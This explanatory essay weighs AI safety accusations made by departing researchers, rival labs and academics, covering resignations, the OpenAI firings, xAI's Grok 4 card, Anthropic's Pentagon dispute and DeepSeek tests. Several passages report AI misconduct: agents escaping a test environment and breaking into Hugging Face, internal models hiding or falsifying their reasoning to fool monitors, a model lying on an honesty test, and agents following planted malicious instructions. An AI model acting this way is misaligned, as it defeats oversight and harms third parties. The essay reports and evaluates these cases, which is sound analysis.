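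OpenAI's terms threatened something employees already owned, which is much harder to defend than the other company's terms, under which a person who refused to sign lost the extra money offered as severance. Both kinds of agreement make silence difficult to interpret, because a former employee who said nothing before mid-2024 may have been content or may have signed.

### Coxon's charge against both companies

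Departing staff had rarely criticized Anthropic publicly before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, although Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) mentioned an Anthropic researcher who left in February, partly to write poetry. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he could compare the two companies as an insider.

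Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly", but he faulted them for different reasons, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were locked in a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and justified the race by assuming that no rival would be as responsible as they were. Coxon was therefore attacking the argument on which Anthropic was founded.

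Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of this answers a charge that Anthropic does less on safety than its rivals, but Coxon's charge was absolute. Anthropic came closer to answering him when it said that the industry should agree on a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models, which at least concedes that the race is a problem.

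Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic gave Coxon unusual support. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

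Hubinger qualified his support by writing that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, a sentence Newport quoted in full in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. According to City AM, he stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Hubinger confirmed the fear and the lack of a plan, and Marks confirmed the race, but neither went as far as Coxon, who said Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

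They also did not confirm what Coxon said about OpenAI, where the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published a post calling a race towards recursive self-improvement risky and favouring binding rules to slow every lab down, so at least one senior person there had thought about the stakes. But Nolan also reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, only weeks after its systems had hacked another company during a test. That fits Coxon's description of a race fairly well.

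### Whether Coxon's exit was marketing

Coxon said that his fears were not a "marketing stunt". He had reason to expect that suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Investors could take a warning that a company's technology might soon be able to "hack anything" as evidence that the technology is powerful.

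The people who made this argument were mostly anonymous or talking about the industry in general. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) describes skeptics who see the companies' own warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. The British politician Darren Jones mentioned claims of "marketing hype" before the share sales when describing the range of opinion, without endorsing them. Some commenters on Newport's post thought AI developers benefited from the fear, and one suspected that the big labs wanted regulation to keep smaller firms out. These claims are about what the industry gains and are not evidence that Coxon was acting on Anthropic's behalf when he resigned from it.

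NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. If so, he gave up Anthropic shares only weeks before the market might have priced them, which counts against the theory. That is a costly signal in the sense described earlier, although its size depends on how many shares he was due.

His message would also have made strange advertising. He urged researchers at the labs to think about whether to keep their heads down or to "call for different conditions", and a company is unlikely to want its best-paid recruits to read that. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, the technology Anthropic's investors were paying for. Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent, was so angry at the posts that he called a boycott of the two companies' consumer products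 "a good start". He guessed that the companies' motive was ideology, because he thought they could stop work on their riskiest systems with almost no effect on projected revenue.

The marketing charge is harder to dismiss in a weaker form, which is that a resignation can help a firm even if the person resigning means to hurt it. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks and OpenAI's did not, and some of the more than 100 million people his posts reached overnight may have concluded that Anthropic was the more serious company. But, as with Yandle's bootleggers, whether his words were true does not depend on who benefits from them.

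### Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson, who quit OpenAI after three and a half years, published an essay in the Atlantic on 3 October 2026 called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

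Robinson thought that this had become too dangerous, and that labs should now run more like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He asked labs to hire safety experts from other industries and, before building much more capable systems, to develop the science needed to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

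The most checkable claim in Robinson's essay is that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of protecting the financial system from collapse. OpenAI could rebut this by naming a few. Instead it said that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its monitoring of models during training. OpenAI had in fact paused some training that summer, so its reply has some basis. But it did so after its models had attacked real systems, and Robinson's complaint was that the company fixed things after they went wrong.

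Better confirmation came from inside the company, when Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", agreeing that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. Mowshowitz collected his comments and several others. Brundage agreed with Robinson and regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment, because it had given people an excuse to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the practice as a massive success. He argued that if the industry had now learned that scaling much further is too dangerous, it had learned this by releasing models and watching what happened.

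Brundage and roon are partly talking about different things. As roon points out, releasing a model can reveal flaws that nobody could have found in a laboratory. Brundage objected to releasing models with flaws the company already knew about, because this gets the product out sooner but teaches the company little. Most people could accept both points. The practical question is how often OpenAI has released models with known flaws while claiming the purpose was to discover unknown ones.

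By Mowshowitz's account, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, and Achiam described him as someone who did not approach the work "from an ideological lens". He therefore doesn't fit the usual picture of a lab critic, and readers who think talk of extinction is far-fetched can still take his complaint seriously. Mowshowitz, who does worry about extinction, thought Robinson's remedies would have suited the models of six months earlier but would be far too weak for a superintelligence.

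### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI fired three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute grew out of an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

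OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. It said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). A week later the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, warning that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

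The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced Korbak's account from X. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

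OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", which it would not describe because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should commit to keeping models open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

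Both accounts connect the firings to information that went outside the company, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was why OpenAI fired them. The written policy and a record of what each person shared could settle whether they broke a rule, but OpenAI has released neither. Establishing OpenAI's reason is harder, because an employer can enforce a genuine rule selectively against people it wants to remove. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rule but hadn't criticised anything. For now, Korbak is inferring other people's motives, and nobody outside OpenAI can check its explanation.

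The firings may discourage other staff from speaking to outsiders, even if OpenAI is telling the truth about them. A researcher there who gets a question from METR now has to wonder which part of the answer might count as a leak. The silence of OpenAI's remaining safety staff is therefore weaker evidence that all is well.

### Staff who have not left

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in late November 2026, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, most of whom had not resigned. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep the most advanced models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

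The sources gave a technical reason. Researchers had relied on making models write out their reasoning step by step so that a monitor could catch a dangerous plan before the model acted on it, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy the people watching. Korbak had warned in October about losing this kind of monitoring. The agreement between the accounts makes them somewhat more credible, although Axios's sources may include people who had worked with him.

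Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is a fair objection to the employees who wanted to keep models internal, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

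Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but a small share of the staff at the two companies. If all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about half of one percent of its staff. They may still include a large share of the people who have tested the newest models, but readers can't tell, because Axios did not say how many worked at each company or in what jobs. In July, more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development. That letter is better evidence that the worry is widespread, though it gives less information about what the signatories had seen.

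Anonymity also prevents readers from checking whether a source owns shares, has a grudge or is about to join a competitor. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. If they testified under oath before Congress, they could be questioned about their own interests as well as their employers' models. They would also have to give their names, and few are likely to do that while they believe they could lose their jobs for it.

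## Charges between competing companies

A rival's claim counted as weak evidence in the worked example, but such claims are sometimes true. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 left enough evidence to check much of what the companies said.

### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Shortly before, an older version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI later apologised, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Safety researchers at two competitors then complained in public.

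Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* gives his reasons: xAI had published no system card and nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities, and its chatbot, Grok, gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Barak said it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also objected to Grok's new "companions", animated characters that he thought would deepen users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

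Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results would have shown a need for more safeguards. A year later, he supported much of what Coxon said about his own employer.

Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Anyone attacking a rival for gain would say the same, so the disclaimer proves little. The rest of his post is more persuasive. He praised xAI's scientists and engineers and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as labs that do publish such reports, which is unlikely to win customers for OpenAI. Still, xAI was trying to sell its models to the Pentagon and to businesses, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*, and the accusers' employers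 stood to gain if it failed.

Those employers had lapses of their own. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had taken months to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Marks admitted some of this, writing that "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google's release practices have issues". He argued that these three at least did some safety assessment before release and documented the results, whereas "xAI does not".

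Marks's last claim went beyond his evidence. He could see that xAI had published nothing, but he could not know what it had done in private, so Barak's word, "unclear", was more accurate. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Nolan reads the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed, as a promise to disclose a model's capabilities and the risks the company found. The commitments set no deadline for a report on any particular model, so the missing disclosure did not clearly break that promise.

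### What xAI published afterwards

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It shows that the missing information mattered. xAI called biology the area of highest concern, because Grok 4 did much better than human experts on two tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virus experiments, the experts scored 22.1% and the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%. On BioLP-Bench, which asks for the mistakes in biological protocols, the experts scored 38.4% and Grok 4 scored 47% and 44%. xAI said it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

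With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. It did worse when it could use tools, completing 14% of the malicious tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. On MASK, an honesty test, it lied 43% of the time.

The card does not show whether xAI tested Grok 4 before releasing it. It describes the versions available to customers in August and attributes much of their good behaviour to instructions in the system prompt, the hidden text that a company puts before every conversation. xAI had changed Grok's prompts after the launch, so an anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong who tested Grok 4 in July and found no meaningful guardrails could have been right even if every number in the card is correct. Unlike the Grok 4 card, xAI's next card, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*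 (2025), states that xAI tested Grok 4 Fast "prior to release".

Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests. On its *Grok 4* page, which gives the release date as 9 July, Microsoft warns that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered through the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak tests. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but it also has an obvious reason not to exaggerate the faults of a model it offers to its own customers.

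xAI has published more regularly since then. It issued a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, a new safety framework that December and a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) it reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, an internal set of harmful requests. This makes the models comparable with each other, but outsiders can't inspect the questions. For Grok 4.6, xAI said that it tests biological capability before releasing a model and that outside evaluators, such as a company called LatchBio, add to its own work.

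Former staff dispute the impression these documents give. One told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", and said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder. The source is anonymous and has left the company, and "zero" is hard to take literally given that the cards exist. But a lab can also write reports to satisfy critics while its managers ignore the results, so the cards are stronger evidence against a charge of secrecy than against a charge of poor safety culture.

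### The Super Bowl advertisement

OpenAI and Anthropic had been on the same side in the argument over Grok, but seven months later they were attacking each other, at first over advertising. Anthropic ran a campaign around the Super Bowl that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak".

His reason, given in a post on X, was that OpenAI's rules forbade the kind of advertisement the campaign mocked, in which an AI adviser interrupts a personal conversation to sell something. That part of his complaint is fairly easy to check, since people can compare the joke with the advertisements they see in ChatGPT. Some exaggeration is acceptable in a satirical advert, but this one invited viewers to believe something specific about a competitor's plans.

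"Doublespeak" is a more serious charge because it concerns Anthropic's character. Altman was suggesting that a company with a reputation for candour had used a misleading advertisement to accuse someone else of misleading people. If the hypocrisy experiments described earlier apply to companies, the charge was well chosen, since audiences punish wrongdoing more when the wrongdoer has moralised about it.

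Each company was also defending the way it makes money. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described OpenAI as betting on mass adoption through free access and advertisements, and Anthropic as selling an ad-free product mainly to businesses. Anthropic lost little by renouncing advertising revenue, which it hardly needed. The exchange provides no evidence about whether either company's models are dangerous.

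### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The argument over the Pentagon later that month had more to do with safety, though Anthropic's objections still allowed many uses of its models in war. Anthropic was already a large supplier to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that his company had been the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, where the military used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Goldman relayed a Washington Post report that a targeting system containing Claude had helped American forces find and rank targets in Iran.

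The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Amodei refused to allow two uses, whether or not they were lawful.

One was mass surveillance of Americans. He argued the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's whole life. A contract that bans only illegal surveillance would permit this.

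The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that these might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to their use now because today's models were too unreliable to run them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that it had not accepted.

By his account, officials threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted, Anthropic said that the Pentagon's latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on either use.

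On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. They accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. The government objected that Anthropic had too many safeguards, the reverse of the usual complaint about labs.

Within hours, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Murgia wrote that OpenAI had taken advantage of the situation, and that Google then did the same.

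### What each company said of the other's safeguards

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, posted on 28 February 2026, OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's". It listed Anthropic's two prohibitions and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would enforce these by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety software and involving cleared staff in the work. It also said that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which are written rules about what a customer may do. It did not name those labs or offer evidence.

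In the staff memo, Amodei had already called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". He wrote it within hours of the deal, apparently before OpenAI had published any of the contract's wording. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), and said it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not say which of its accusations he still believed.

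The contract passages that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", the principle that Anthropic had rejected, and then add limits. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where the law or the Pentagon's own rules require human control, but this clause doesn't forbid that use where they don't require it. OpenAI said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen its limits. In the published passages, however, only one Pentagon directive carries a version date, and that directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

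OpenAI's stronger argument on weapons was that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, while the deal covered only the cloud. That limit would rule out a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its connection. It would less clearly prevent software in a data centre from picking targets and sending orders over a network, which would come close to what Amodei described.

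OpenAI changed the surveillance terms of its contract three days after signing it. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The 2 March version says the system shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it specifically covers commercially bought personal data, the example Amodei had given. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for argument, but the second version is clearly better than the first. OpenAI said the addition was meant to make its principles as clear as possible. Critics could fairly reply that the first version had left a gap, although a company concerned only with appearances would have had less reason to close it.

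OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were better than Anthropic's is harder to assess. OpenAI qualified it with "based on what we know", and neither company's full contract is public. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it emerged in court that the government had complained about Claude refusing some of its requests, and that Anthropic later resolved those problems. So the version of Claude the government used did have guardrails inside the model, which contradicts a strong reading of OpenAI's charge. A weaker reading could still be true if Anthropic resolved the problems by loosening those guardrails.

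Both companies had commercial reasons for what they said. OpenAI had won classified work and didn't want to look like a lab that would agree to anything, especially since it had removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies in 2024. Anthropic had lost the government's business and wanted its refusal to seem necessary, because it would look like a poor negotiator if OpenAI had obtained the same protections.

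But OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. Some of its employees went further and supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, according to Anthropic's (2026) appeal brief. They had some self-interest too, because a government that could blacklist Anthropic over its safeguards could also blacklist other labs.

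Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. As a plaintiff, it has an incentive to name a large figure, and its total sales were growing quickly. Goldman reported in early March that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks, partly because of demand for its coding models. The refusal was still a costly signal in the sense used earlier, because Anthropic had already heard the threats when it refused and could not have been sure of that growth.

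### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March, along with Trump's order to federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). She ruled fully for Anthropic in August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Lin described the record offered to justify these actions as "slim" and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.

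The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to the other designation and was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. It refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

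According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority had two main pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable, and they thought it was.

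The two rulings differ mainly over motive. Lin held that the statute before her required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic without disputing either point or finding that the company had acted in bad faith. It read the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as covering a supplier that creates a risk without ill intent. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

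On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties supported the request. Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before he made the formal determination, and the officials called "conclusion first and justification later" a mark of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that labs would stop building safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked.

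On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case and Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on Claude remain exposed to the surviving designation.

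### American labs on DeepSeek

An American lab that accuses a Chinese one can raise national security concerns as well as appeal to its customers. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed investors in American AI companies, Amodei told the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested for national security risks. The test checks whether a model will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find with a search engine or in a textbook. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all against producing such information.

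But he added that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet, though later ones might be. He did not give the score, the questions or the name of the model, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the test.

Amodei was promoting a policy as well as a product. About a week before the interview, he had published an essay arguing for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and evidence that Chinese labs were careless about bioweapons would support his argument. He seems sincere about China. In his 2026 statement on the Pentagon, he wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure also comes from him, but a company that only wanted to hurt a competitor would have kept those customers.

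The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, later ran its own tests of several DeepSeek models and published the results on 30 September 2025. R1-0528, which the centre called DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

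The centre's results support the charge that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, although the centre did not repeat Anthropic's biology test. Like Anthropic, the centre has an interest in the findings, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone can download these DeepSeek models, so a sceptic with enough computing power can run similar attacks without trusting Anthropic or the Commerce Department.

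DeepSeek does not seem to have answered Amodei directly. The nearest thing to a reply is its paper on R1 in Nature, also from September 2025. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that an additional risk control system raised it to a superior standard. It conceded that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that people could retrain a public model to remove its protections. People who download R1 can also run it without the risk control system.

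The comparison with GPT-4o is a reasonable defence against the suggestion that DeepSeek was uniquely reckless, since OpenAI had released that model only eight months before R1. Barak's attack on xAI also supports DeepSeek slightly, because he wrote that R1, though easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needed a jailbreak. If so, R1 had some blocks, though perhaps none on the questions that Anthropic asked.

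### Which charges survive the four checks

Readers can assess a company's charge against a competitor by checking whether it is specific, whether anyone with an opposing interest supports it, whether the accuser meets the same standard and whether later evidence confirmed it.

| Charge | Specific? | Support from an opposed interest | Accuser's own record | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI released Grok 4 without a system card | Yes | xAI did not deny it | OpenAI and Google had lapses; Marks said Anthropic had issues too | Confirmed: the card is dated six weeks after release |
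| xAI did nothing to test Grok 4 before release | Yes | None; its adviser denied it | Better, by Marks's account | Unresolved |
| Anthropic's advertisement was dishonest | Partly | None | OpenAI faced the same charge from Amodei weeks later | Depends on how ChatGPT's advertisements work |
| OpenAI's Pentagon safeguards were "theater" | No | OpenAI tightened its wording | Anthropic also relied on contract terms | Mixed |
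| Other labs removed guardrails for military customers | No, it named no lab | None | Unknown, since its safeguards run on classified networks | Mixed for Anthropic |
| DeepSeek's model had no blocks on bioweapons information | Partly | DeepSeek admitted that jailbreaks work | Anthropic did not publish the test | Supports weak safeguards, but not "no blocks" |

Readers could check for themselves that xAI had published no system card, so Barak's connection to OpenAI doesn't weaken that charge. OpenAI also published no system card for GPT-4.1, which makes its researcher's complaint slightly awkward but doesn't excuse xAI. Marks's claim that xAI had done no testing remains unproven, and xAI could still answer it by publishing dated records of any tests.

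The evidence also supports a narrower version of Amodei's charge against DeepSeek. Common attacks easily bypassed R1's safeguards, as DeepSeek partly admitted and government testers measured. His claim that it was the worst model for bioweapons information still depends on a private test by a competitor.

The evidence is more mixed in the Pentagon dispute. The published text supports the criticisms that OpenAI's first wording on surveillance was weaker than its second, and that its ban on autonomous weapons depends partly on policies the Pentagon writes. Amodei's accusation of "straight up lies" would require evidence of what Altman knew when he spoke, and Amodei supplied none. OpenAI's claim to have the better safeguards is no better supported, because the public would need to see both contracts and know something about how the Pentagon uses the models to confirm it.

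The companies' conduct is also evidence against the harshest accusations they made about each other. Anthropic kept its two restrictions when the government threatened to blacklist it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its principles are only doublespeak. OpenAI opposed the blacklisting of Anthropic, its closest competitor, although it could have gained customers by saying nothing.

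## Charges between groups of researchers

Academics and nonprofit researchers also accuse each other of neglecting safety. Often both sides are sincere, because they use the word "safety" to mean different things. They compete for grants, press coverage and legislators' attention, but they don't sell chatbots, so commercial rivalry explains much less of what they say about each other than it does for AI companies.

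People who worry about different dangers from AI can look at how the others spend their time and honestly call it negligent. One example is the reported use of Claude in a system that helped American forces find targets in Iran. An engineer who works on weapons safety would ask how often the system picks the wrong target and who dies when it does. A researcher who studies misalignment might care more about whether a later, far more capable Claude would still obey its makers. Someone who expects such a model to escape control whatever its makers do would say the only safe choice is not to build it.

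### Present harms and the 2023 pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on threats to human survival, published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

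They agreed with some of the letter, such as its call for watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But they said the letter stirred up fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing. They listed these as worker exploitation, data theft, the explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

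The best argument Gebru and her colleagues made was that if people talk about AI as a being that might turn on humanity, they may start to blame the machine for harm that a company caused. The group wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted artists, gig workers and the people traumatised by filtering AI outputs to have a say.

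The letter's signatories could reply that they were also trying to restrain AI developers, since a pause would have applied to companies. But it would have done little for people whom existing systems were already harming.

### Khlaaf and Shoker in 2026

Heidy Khlaaf makes a similar case as an engineer. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, and in 2020 and 2021 she worked at OpenAI, assessing the risks of its coding tool, Codex. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West, objects that AI developers compare their technology's dangers to those of the nuclear age but discard the safety thresholds that age produced. No legislature has yet decided how much risk from AI a society should tolerate, so the developers decide for themselves. On this account, talk of extinction not only distracts people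 but also gives the labs an excuse to replace tested engineering standards with their own.

The website of Khlaaf's institute, AI Now, also carries an Intercept report on Pentagon contracts in which AI companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to the institute, Khlaaf called the idea behind this arrangement dubious. The companies would be telling the military which dangers to expect from products they were selling to it.

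In 2026 Khlaaf said that Anthropic had, since its first safety policy, focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current AI can do, including ordinary chatbot errors. She thought the company was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her complaint has some basis, since people have misused Claude to commit fraud, try to write malware and steal Mexican government data.

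Anthropic's best answer is its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which suggests that a lab worried about extinction can also act on near-term dangers. But Anthropic accepted other military work, and the dispute doesn't resolve Khlaaf's point about who sets the thresholds. Robinson's essay on OpenAI supports Khlaaf's wider complaint that labs neglect established safety engineering.

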